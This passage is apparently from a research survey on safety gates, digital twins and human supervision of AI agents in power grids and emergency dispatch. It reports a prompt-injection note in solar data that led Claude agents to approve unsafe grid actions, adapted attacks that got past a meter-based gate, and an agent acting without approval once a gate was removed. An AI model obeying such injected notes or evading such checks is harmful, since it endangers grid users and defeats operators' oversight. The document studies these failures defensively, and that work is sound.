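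A suitable fallback may also be hard to find. For ambulance dispatch, an obvious candidate, sending the nearest free vehicle, fails when the list of vehicles is wrong, as London's was in 1992.

### Shields and permission gates

A shield applies the same principle to agents that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The rules can involve time, as in "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". The shield can list the safe actions for the agent before each choice, or let the agent choose and replace only the unsafe choices. Either way, it interferes as little as possible. The simplified model must allow for everything the real surroundings might do, or the shield will permit unsafe actions.

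Nobody can compute such a list for every command that a language model might write, so a safety gate for an LLM agent usually examines one proposed action at a time. The simplest gates check only whether the agent has permission. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built one for a twin of the Greek transmission grid. It enforces four rules:

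- The agent can run only tools on an approved list.
- It can take only a limited number of steps.
- It can't change or trigger anything without an operator's approval.
- Every number that the operator sees comes from the calculation software, not from the language model.

The gate enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs with four language models and added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. When the researchers removed the gate, the model they tested carried out the action without approval in all 45 runs where approval was required. In the nuclear control-room experiment, by contrast, the effect of the protections depended on the model. The Greek gate gives more uniform results because ordinary code enforces its rules whatever the model writes.

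The rules do not check whether an approved action is safe. In three runs, the agent asked to act on one power line when the operator had requested two. The gate correctly held these mistaken proposals for approval, but a script played the operator and approved the proposals. A person or another program still has to work out what each action would do to the grid.

### TwinGridShield

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives that job to a digital twin. An agent can propose to change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some customers' supply or do nothing. The gate works in four steps:

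1. It checks that the command has the right form and names real equipment.
2. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows.
3. It checks that the grid stays in one piece, that no line or generator exceeds its limits, and that the action doesn't cut off too many customers or critical ones.
4. If everything passes, it releases the command. Otherwise nothing happens, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the violated limits.

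The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can't bypass the gate. Rafy proves that no released command breaks the gate's limits as long as every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin predicts the result exactly.

Rafy tested the gate, TwinGridShield, on a standard grid with 14 connection points. A random program supplied the proposals instead of a language model. In 500 trials that represented attacks, it proposed 421 unsafe actions. Checking only the form of the commands stopped none of them, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield stopped all of them and rejected no safe actions.

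The perfect score shows less than it seems to, as Rafy explains. The same twin decided which actions counted as unsafe and which ones the gate released, so the test confirms that the program follows its own rule. A second experiment is more informative because it gave the gate wrong information:

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released: wrong measurements of demand | Unsafe actions released: line ratings too optimistic |
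|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

A line's rating is the most power it can safely carry. If the twin lists a rating of 100 megawatts for a line that can safely carry only 80, the gate releases actions that overload the line by bringing its flow to between 80 and 100 megawatts. Wrong ratings did more damage than wrong measurements because every rating was too high, whereas errors in measured demand went in both directions and partly cancelled out.

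Engineers could compensate with a safety margin and allow only 80 megawatts on this line, but the gate would then refuse some safe actions if the rating of 100 megawatts was right. Rafy treats this choice as a matter of operating policy.

The experiment has other limits. Rafy invented the line ratings, and the calculation leaves out voltage. The gate tests only one action at a time, so a series of actions that each pass could still bring the grid to a state where failure is unavoidable.

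### A shared assumption

Xia (*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, 2026) points out that simplex and shields both assume the check receives the system's true state. A gate on a digital twin assumes this too, and also that the twin's records of the equipment are right.

Some shields allow for uncertainty about the state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) simulated an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. The software produces a set of plausible positions instead of a single estimate, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. The aircraft generally left the taxiway less often, but it sometimes got stuck because no action was safe for every position. It was more likely to complete its run than with an ordinary shield when the sets were designed to contain the true position 95%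 of the time, but less likely when they were designed to do so 99% of the time or more, because it got stuck so often.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates a range for how often the camera software makes each kind of mistake. Its guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within those ranges. This assumption is reasonable for fog or glare if the data include them, but not when an adversary can choose the errors.

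### Xia's experiment: falsified measurements

Xia studied a decision that operators of local grids face when many customers have solar panels. Exported solar power raises the voltage nearby, so the operator caps exports. When the operator receives a request for a group of solar systems to export more, it has to decide whether the voltage would stay within its limit. The upper limit in this study is 1.05 times the nominal voltage.

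The experiment used a standard test feeder, a local network that branches out from a substation, with 123 connection points and 26 solar systems. One simulation served as the real grid, which the gates couldn't access. A separate model, built from the operator's records, served as the digital twin. Xia designed 1,654 requests to fall near the limit. The safe ones would bring the highest voltage to between 1.040 and 1.0495, and the unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

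An operator has few sensors of its own on such a feeder, so software estimates the voltages from those sensors, demand forecasts and reports that the solar systems send through their manufacturers' internet services. Xia cites a 2025 security study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and internet services of three major manufacturers. Statistical tests look for readings that contradict the others, but they work poorly for the solar reports because little other data overlaps with them. An adversary who controls the reports can therefore shift the voltage estimate without causing much contradiction.

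The agent and an ordinary twin gate both rely on this estimate. If it is wrong, the agent can propose an unsafe action and the gate can approve it, much as the UK's two flight-plan computers both stopped on the same plan in 2023. Xia addresses this by supplying the gate with readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator by another route. The study assumes that the adversary can't alter these readings.

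The gate doesn't just compare the meters with the estimate. It recalculates the safety claim from each reading:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

In an example with invented numbers, the voltage limit is 1.050, and the twin predicts that the extra export will raise the voltage at one point by 0.010. The true voltage there is 1.046, which the meter reads correctly, but falsified solar reports have lowered the estimate to 1.036.

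- The twin gate calculates 1.036 + 0.010 = 1.046, which is below the limit, so it approves.
- The meter gate calculates 1.046 + 0.010 = 1.056, which is above the limit, so it rejects.

The meter gate approves a request only if the twin gate also approves it and the inequality holds at four metered points. It can then carry out part of the request, usually a quarter or a half, and check that the voltage responds as predicted. At each metered point, an approved request can therefore exceed the limit by at most the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise.

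### Results under attack

With accurate data the twin gate worked well. It approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Under attack it approved 95% of unsafe requests, while the meter gate approved 3.1%. Xia also tested several cheaper remedies:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved (falsified data) | Safe requests rejected (accurate data) |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
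| Same, with the limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with the limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Twin, plus a recalculation from fresh solar reports | 82% | 18% |
| Twin, plus a comparison of meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Twin, plus a recalculation from meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Twin, plus a recalculation from meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the solar systems again hardly helped because the adversary could repeat the false values. Comparing the meter readings with the estimate missed many attacks because a small difference looks like ordinary meter error. A stricter limit on this difference blocked more attacks but also rejected most or all of the safe requests.

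The first column is based on 147 unsafe requests, so the 3.1% figure is quite uncertain (95% interval 1.3% to 7.3%). The meter gate approved none of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, while the twin gate approved 83% of them.

The meter gate rejects 22% of safe requests, mostly because of meter error. Suppose the true voltage is 1.038 and a request would raise it by 0.010, to a safe 1.048. A meter with a typical error might read 1.041, so the gate would calculate 1.051 and reject the request. Before Xia added the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Most requests on a real feeder would probably be further from the limit, so the gate would reject a smaller share of safe requests overall. With meters three times as accurate, the version without a trial step rejected 9%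 of these near-limit requests.

Xia also tested feeding the same four meter readings into the operator's estimate, after adjusting both methods to reject about the same number of safe requests. The improved estimate still let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the recalculation. The false solar reports outweighed the true readings, which moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back towards the truth. Giving all the solar reports much less weight reduced the 32% to 10%, and this version did better than the meter gate when the adversary controlled only some of the solar systems. But it requires the operator to know in advance which source to distrust.

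### An adversary who knows the gate

Those attacks aimed to deceive the twin gate. Xia then gave the adversary full knowledge of each gate and its settings, but not of the meter readings it would receive.

The adapted attack exposed a serious weakness in the meter gate, which took the current voltage from an independent source but still used solar reports to predict the rise. In tests on 300 new requests, of which 143 were unsafe, the attack got 87% of the unsafe ones past the gate. Xia repaired the gate by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands. The best attack found after that got 20% through, compared with 78% against the estimate that included meter readings. Even an adversary who could see the readings got only 23% through.

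Most of the remaining failures were small. Among requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%, the repaired gate approved 1.7%. But 20% is more realistic than 3.1% for an attack on a gate whose design is public, and even 20% may be too low, because the adversary chose from a fixed pool of 18 attacks per request. Xia had predicted that at least 90% of the adapted attacks would change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did.

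### Wrong records without an adversary

Mistakes in the operator's records can also cause a gate to approve unsafe requests. A local grid has three phases with separate voltages, and a small solar system usually connects to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on that phase instead of the correct one. In these cases the twin gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the meter gate approved 12%.

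The meters help less here because, although their readings are independent of the solar reports, interpreting them depends on the operator's records of which phase each meter is on. A wrong label in those records affects both the twin and the interpretation of the meter. The trial step is useful for this kind of mistake, although meter error can hide a small mismatch. Without the trial step, the meter gate approved 28%.

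When the data about a power line was wrong, the meter gate reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10%. Errors about a switch were large enough for the ordinary bad-data tests to catch. In those cases, the twin gate approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

Ordinary errors in an operator's records could cause more unsafe approvals than attacks. Suppose that one unsafe request in 20 involves a wrong phase label and one in 1,000 comes during an attack. Wrong labels would lead the meter gate to approve 0.05 × 12% = 0.6% of all unsafe requests. Attacks would add 0.001 × 20% = 0.02%, even at the higher approval rate for an adapted attack. Such an operator would gain more from correcting its records than from buying better meters.

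### Claude models as the operator's agent

The gate results apply to any source of requests, including an ordinary program. Xia also tested whether AI agents would make the twin gate's mistake when checking was optional. Three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, handled requests using tools to run the estimate, consult the twin, read meters and try part of a request. Each tool's output included the source of its data. Xia compared the models with a simple script that relied on the estimate.

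The table gives the number of unsafe requests that ended with a voltage above the limit when no gate stood in the way:

| Decision-maker | Falsified data (58 runs) | Falsified data and injected note (29 runs) | Wrong phase label (23 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contrary to Xia's expectation, the agents did not fail as the twin gate did. They read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, noticed that the readings were above the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. None of the 174 runs with falsified data alone ended in a violation. This is strong evidence that the agents can do much better than a program that trusts its data, but weaker evidence about how rarely they fail, because the runs repeated the same 29 requests across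 three models and two versions of the attack. If only the distinct requests counted as independent tests, the result would support a failure rate below about 10%.

The prompt injection was a note that appeared to come from the company managing the solar systems and said that no verification was needed. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places. One sentence in a data field is a mild attack, and a persistent attacker might do more damage, as in the simulated nuclear control room.

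Telling the agents exactly how to check had no clear benefit. With wrong phase labels, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, while Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. The written rules were also simpler than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed them exactly caused six violations.

The meter gate blocked seven of the eight violations in the table when Xia applied it to the decisions the agents had made without instructions. The agents' own caution led them to release only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested in safe cases with accurate data, compared with 96% for the trusting script behind the meter gate.

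### A voluntary or compulsory check

In another trial, Haiku and Sonnet could use the meter gate as a tool. In one version they could submit any decision, while in the other the grid carried out only decisions the gate had verified. The falsified data always came with the injected note.

| Decision-maker | Violations in 164 unsafe runs, voluntary check | Violations in 164 unsafe runs, compulsory check |
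|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never uses the check | 72 | 0 |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce the agents' violations. They rose slightly, but the increases are consistent with chance. Haiku had already used the check in 93% of the voluntary runs, and Sonnet in all of them. Nearly all the violations came from decisions that the check had verified, mostly with wrong phase labels, so forcing the agents to use it couldn't prevent them. For these agents, a more accurate check would help more than a stricter rule about using it.

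Making the check compulsory matters when an agent wouldn't call it otherwise. The script never called it, so the compulsory version blocked all its violations along with every safe release. A real agent could also start skipping the check after a model update or a more persuasive injected message. Compulsion reduced the solar power released in safe cases by five percentage points for Haiku and two for Sonnet, and neither difference was statistically significant. That reduction seems reasonable for a protection that doesn't rely on the agent choosing to call the check.

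### How far the results extend

Xia's study is a preprint by one author, who built the simulated grid, the attacks, the gates and the agents' tools. The adapted attack showed that the gate's designer can overlook a weakness, and an outside group might find others. The study used only one feeder, and all the near-limit requests came from the same part of it. Settings tuned to reject 10% of safe requests rejected 15% to 18% of new safe requests, so an operator would have to adjust and test a gate on its own network.

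The simulation also examined the grid only at single moments, so it did not cover changes that occur while the gate is working. Reading the meters on request takes minutes, which is acceptable for a decision to export more solar power but too slow for one that must be made within seconds.

The only harm from refusing a request in this experiment was the lost solar energy. Inaction in an emergency can cause harm, so a gate on emergency actions needs a fallback controller that can act, and engineers have to count wrong refusals as dangerous failures too.

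The method also needs a quantity that two instruments can measure and a limit to compare it with. In ambulance dispatch, a gate could compare the locations given by the vehicle's tracking device and the crew's phone, or block a dispatch that would leave a district with fewer than two free ambulances. But a second instrument can't easily measure how ill a caller is, because the main evidence is often what the caller says.

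Fair dispatch is even harder to check. Suppose a gate checks that the agent sends the nearest free ambulance. The agent could pass every time while moving idle ambulances towards the city centre, where most calls come from. People in the outer districts would wait longer, even though no single decision broke a rule. A city could set a limit, such as allowing no district's median wait to exceed the city's by more than two minutes, but it could check this only after weeks of calls. By then some patients would already have waited too long, so this kind of check can correct an agent's behaviour but can't stop a harmful action in advance.

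## Experiments on human supervisors

Designers usually rely on a human supervisor for judgements that no automatic check can make, such as how ill a caller is. The supervisor can approve each action or veto it in time to stop it, as at the two middle authority levels. The supervisor can also set limits in advance and let the agent act alone within them, while ordinary software enforces the limits.

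How much protection a supervisor adds depends mainly on how many of the agent's unsafe actions she would catch.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an agent sends one operator 200 proposals an hour. She has 3,600 / 200 = 18 seconds for each, without a break. If one proposal in 500 is unsafe and she catches 70% of those, the number that get past her is:

200 × 1/500 × 0.30 = 0.12 an hour

That is about one unsafe action per eight-hour shift, or about 1,050 a year if the agent runs around the clock. To reduce that to one a year, the operators would have to catch 99.97% of unsafe proposals.

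The operator will also reject some safe proposals. If she rejects 2% of them, she makes about four wrong rejections an hour and 0.28 correct ones, or 14 wrong for every correct one. She then learns from experience that her doubts are usually mistaken.

An obvious remedy is to show her only the riskiest proposals. Suppose software picks out ten an hour, which gives her six minutes for each, and she now catches 95% of the unsafe ones she sees:

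| Arrangement | Unsafe actions per hour | One passes every |
|---|---|---|
| She checks all 200 and catches 70% | 0.12 | 8 hours |
| She checks 10, which include 80% of the unsafe ones | 0.096 | 10 hours |
| She checks 10, which include 99% of the unsafe ones | 0.024 | 42 hours |

In the middle row, giving the supervisor twenty times as long to review each proposal barely helps, because a fifth of the unsafe proposals never reach her. The main protection is now the software that chooses what she sees.

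An automatic gate that screens proposals before they reach the operator would help more. If it stops 97% of unsafe proposals, only one reaches her every 83 hours. If she still catches 70% of those, one gets through about every 280 hours. But she would then see an unsafe proposal only about once in ten shifts, and she probably would not stay as alert with so rarely anything to find.

### Bainbridge's ironies

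Psychologists described this problem long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators of industrial plants and, for some examples, pilots. Engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, she argued, and then leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. She gave four reasons why this tends to fail:

1. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may be an inexperienced one when she takes over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so she needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.
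2. Understanding the situation takes time. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.
3. People can't watch for rare events. Even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.
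4. The computer is there because it decides faster or better than a person. The operator therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. London's dispatch computer did less harm when it froze than when it kept making plausible proposals.

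Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on earlier studies, so it gives no catch rate to replace the 70%. It does suggest that the figure might fall as automation improves, because supervisors get less practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her idea to the training and procedures that are supposed to make operators reliable. Engineers use these to make people's behaviour less variable, but few of these measures would work if people didn't adapt. London's radio operators adapted when they helped correct dispatch mistakes. A supervisor who can only click "approve" or "reject" has lost most of the freedom to adapt.

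### Losing track of the process

Experiments in the 1990s tested part of Bainbridge's argument. Researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early form of AI based on written rules, and then made the system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

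A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), divided a simulated control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with different divisions of these functions between themselves and a computer, which sometimes failed. The results were less tidy than a rule that more automation means less awareness:

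- Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse.
- When the computer chose among the options, people had a lower workload and better awareness, but performance improved only slightly.
- When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

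In simulator trials with thirty people, recovery was harder when operators no longer carried out actions themselves. An operator who approves an agent's proposals is in the same position. The trials can't show how large the effect would be after months of shifts, though operators' skills would probably fade further in that time.

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she finishes in time:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

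An operator who has ten seconds to veto an agent's plan may need five seconds to look up from another task, 20 to work out that the plan is wrong and three to cancel it. Her veto would come 18 seconds too late, so in practice the agent would act alone. By contrast, when the UK's flight-plan software stopped in 2023, controllers still had four hours of processed data, which gave people time to start cutting traffic.

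### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. A dispatcher can make an error of commission, such as sending a distant ambulance because the software proposed it, or an error of omission, such as missing an emergency because the software didn't flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which people monitor a system too little.

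They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most control rooms meet these conditions. For example, an operator who answers phone calls while an agent runs the traffic signals has good reason to focus on the calls rather than the signals.

Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A utility therefore can't fix a weak approval step by telling operators to check more carefully or by adding a colleague who looks at the same screen.

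Complacency can also be a sensible response to experience. An operator who has seen 499 safe proposals in a row and has a caller on the line may be right to focus on the caller. She may then miss the unsafe proposal because it looks like the others.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Supervisors can also fail by ignoring good advice. A randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year, found signs of this among working dispatchers. When a patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher must recognise it from what the caller says, send an ambulance and a doctor, and tell the caller how to give CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation).

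Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second during the calls, based on the conversation so far. If the probability passed a threshold, the model could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen, which the dispatcher could follow or ignore.

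From September 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomly showed or hid the alert on 5,242 calls in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest. They then analysed the 654 that were confirmed cardiac arrests and met their other criteria:

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
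| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the model flagged 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group that saw the alerts, dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged on their screens. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised those 22 and identified the others about 20 seconds sooner.

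The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the alerts were false. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, so even a model that wrongly flags just 2.6% of the other calls produces far more false alerts than true ones. When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 56% of the time. Following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests in the two groups combined, but it would also have required 1,519 more urgent ambulance dispatches, or about 28 for each extra cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues put the increase at 2.7% of urgent dispatches. That might be worthwhile for a service with ambulances to spare, but most of the alerts an individual dispatcher sees are false.

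The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the alerts. Dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so acting on every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point difference the researchers had used to set the trial's size. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% interval from about two points worse to seven points better.

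The 90.5% is also much higher than the 77.5% that dispatchers achieved across all cardiac arrests. The trial excluded some kinds of call, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap could also mean that people and the model tend to miss the same hard calls. A human and a model would then make a weaker pair than their separate scores suggest, like the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote.

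Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Every dispatcher saw alerts on some calls and could have learned from these to recognise cardiac arrests on calls without alerts. The researchers also thought the dispatchers should have had more training. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the system didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher couldn't tell an alert prompted by a description of gasping from one prompted by a misheard word.

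The model is old by 2026 standards, and a newer one would probably make fewer false alerts. If a newer model flagged the same share of cardiac arrests but only a tenth as many other calls, about two in three alerts would be correct. Dispatchers might then follow the alerts more often, but false alerts would be harder to notice.

### Studies since then

Few researchers have repeated this kind of test. The September 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* classified five studies as dealing with dispatch support and operational decisions. Three of them developed models from past records, one compared a language model with experts on written scenarios, and only one was a randomised trial.

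*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of how dispatch nurses choose between patients when more need an ambulance than there are ambulances. The trial randomly assigned adults who needed a low-priority ambulance to a nurse with computer-generated risk scores or to the usual procedure. The scores help the nurse make a choice she already knows she has to make and, unlike the Copenhagen alert, don't interrupt her with a suspicion that is usually false. The main outcome depended on which patient got the first available ambulance, so it measured the decision rather than the accuracy of the scores.

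Other work compares AI with dispatchers instead of testing them together. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a proof-of-concept study that compared AI-generated CPR instructions with those dispatchers gave on 12 real emergency calls. If larger studies confirm that the AI does better, a dispatch centre would still have to find out whether dispatchers use its instructions well while questioning the caller and sending the crew.

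*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent for nuclear control rooms that suggests how to carry out emergency procedures while it estimates the operator's condition. A cognitive model, a program that imitates human memory and attention, predicts how long each step will take the operator and where she may get confused. Another part estimates how likely she is to make an error. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the agent cannot proceed without the operator's approval.

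The idea fills a gap, since an approval system normally has no information about whether its operator is overloaded. But the tests use the same cognitive model to simulate the operator, so they can't show how real people would respond. The gate may also require a human decision just when the operator is least fit to make one, because a high predicted chance of human error adds to the risk. It might be better then to slow the process down or call a colleague.

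### Do people and AI do better together?

There are much larger collections of experiments from outside control rooms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the second result puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

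The result depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, with g = 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with g = −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
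| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the analysis, as an operator does when approving an agent's actions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at the task overrule the AI in the wrong cases. If so, supervision by approval would work best when the agent is worse than its operator, which is when supervision is least needed, and it would add less as agents improve.

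In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find papers and extract data, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from less than a tenth of the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

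AI explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more when the AI explained its output. Both analyses suggest dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. In dispatch, an agent might track vehicles and road closures while a person judges how urgent each call is.

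These averages can't show whether an agent needs a supervisor, because most of the experiments counted every error equally. In the example of the operator with 200 proposals an hour, the agent alone makes two errors per 1,000 proposals, both unsafe actions. With the operator, there are about 20 wrong rejections and 0.6 unsafe actions. Accuracy falls from 99.8% to 97.9%, so a study of accuracy would find that she makes the system worse. But she reduces the total harm if an unsafe action does more than 14 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

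### Conditions for effective supervision

Designers can measure how much time a supervisor needs by putting real operators in a simulator, interrupting them with other work, and recording how long they take to notice and correct a bad action. If the slower operators take 40 seconds, a ten-second veto window shouldn't count as a protection. The same kind of test can measure what share of unsafe proposals operators catch, but measuring a rate of 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 unsafe proposals. Hiding artificial failures in the live system would produce unsafe proposals faster, but Bainbridge warned that operators then stop trusting the system.

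The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If half of the unsafe proposals result from false data and she sees only that data, she can't catch that half, so her overall catch rate falls from 70% to 35%. In the earlier example, an unsafe action would then pass every four hours instead of every eight. The independent meter readings that improved Xia's automatic gate would help a person for the same reason. In dispatch, a short call to the crew could provide independent information.

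Operators need practice to stay competent. If an operator ran the process by hand for one hour of each eight-hour shift, the agent would lose an eighth of its working time, and many managers would regard that as waste. Simulator sessions take less of that time but can't include faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies rather than fixed responses. The need for practice will grow as people who learned the manual job retire. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of 1983 were still relying on the skills of former manual operators.

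Formal authority to stop the agent has to work in practice. The operator in the example is wrong in 14 of every 15 rejections. If her manager treats each of those 14 as a mistake, she will soon stop rejecting anything. Her decision must also reach everyone who might act on the original proposal, which did not happen when the weapon alert at Kenwood High School was cancelled.

Stopping an agent is useful only if there is a workable fallback. An emergency call centre, for example, needs people who can take over the calls. If the fallback is a manual procedure, its capacity limits how much work the agent can safely take on. If an agent handles three times as many calls as the staff could manage, the supervisor can't stop it without leaving calls unanswered.

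Finally, one person can supervise only a limited number of agents. Suppose each agent needs a decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes 90 seconds. If the supervisor should be busy no more than 70% of the time, she can handle 0.7 × 600 / 90 = 4.7 agents, so four in practice. This assumes that requests arrive independently. If a storm makes all four agents need a decision at once, the last waits four and a half minutes before she looks at it. Waymo's cars were trapped by a larger queue of the same kind. The centre should therefore base the limit on the worst hour it expects to handle.

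### When to act without approval

Some processes move too fast for a person to intervene. Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds and without warning needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. There was no time to consult anyone before the automatic system pulled the F-16 out of its dive.

Requiring approval can do more harm than good even when a person has enough time to decide. In the earlier example, approval prevents 1.4 unsafe actions per 1,000 proposals but delays all 1,000. If a delay does more than 1/714 as much harm as an unsafe action, approval does more harm than it prevents, even before counting wrong rejections. A 20-second delay could easily exceed that threshold for an ambulance approaching a red light, while an hour's delay might do no harm when an agent is disconnecting power lines according to a maintenance plan.

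This is a strong case against having people approve every action, but they can still control fast agents by deciding beforehand what the agents may do. Bainbridge observed that people solve problems impressively when they have time and less well when they don't, so setting limits in advance gives them better conditions for judgement than an 18-second approval does. A traffic engineer can spend a week working out how long a cross street can stay at red before queues block the fire station, a calculation no operator could do while an ambulance approaches.

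Such limits have the weaknesses of any automatic check. For example, a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful result. Limiting the total helps. The city might let the agent hold a cross street for up to 90 seconds, no more than five times an hour, and send all further requests to an operator. Permission could also lapse when conditions leave the operating envelope. Ordinary software has to enforce these rules, because an agent that has misread the situation may also misjudge whether it is still within its limits.

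The operator then deals only with actions outside the limits. If 195 of the 200 actions an hour fall within them, she has 12 minutes for each of the other five. She still needs the skill to judge these, but she gets less practice than before. The engineers who set the limits also have to keep reviewing them, because a safe limit can become unsafe after a new housing estate opens or a road closes.

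Bainbridge advised against building a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable and people can neither intervene in time nor set limits they trust. An infrastructure operator often has an easier option, which is to use the agent for planning and leave fast actions to fixed logic, such as classic signal preemption.

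## Operating records of automated systems

Fixed logic and learned software already run some physical processes without asking anyone, and a few of these systems have run for long enough to leave a record. What the record is worth depends on how much the system may do, where it works, how long it has run and what its results are compared with:

| System | Authority level | Operating envelope | Exposure | Comparison group |
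|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metros | Acts alone | Closed tracks with known trains and stations | Public service since 1981 | Metros with drivers |
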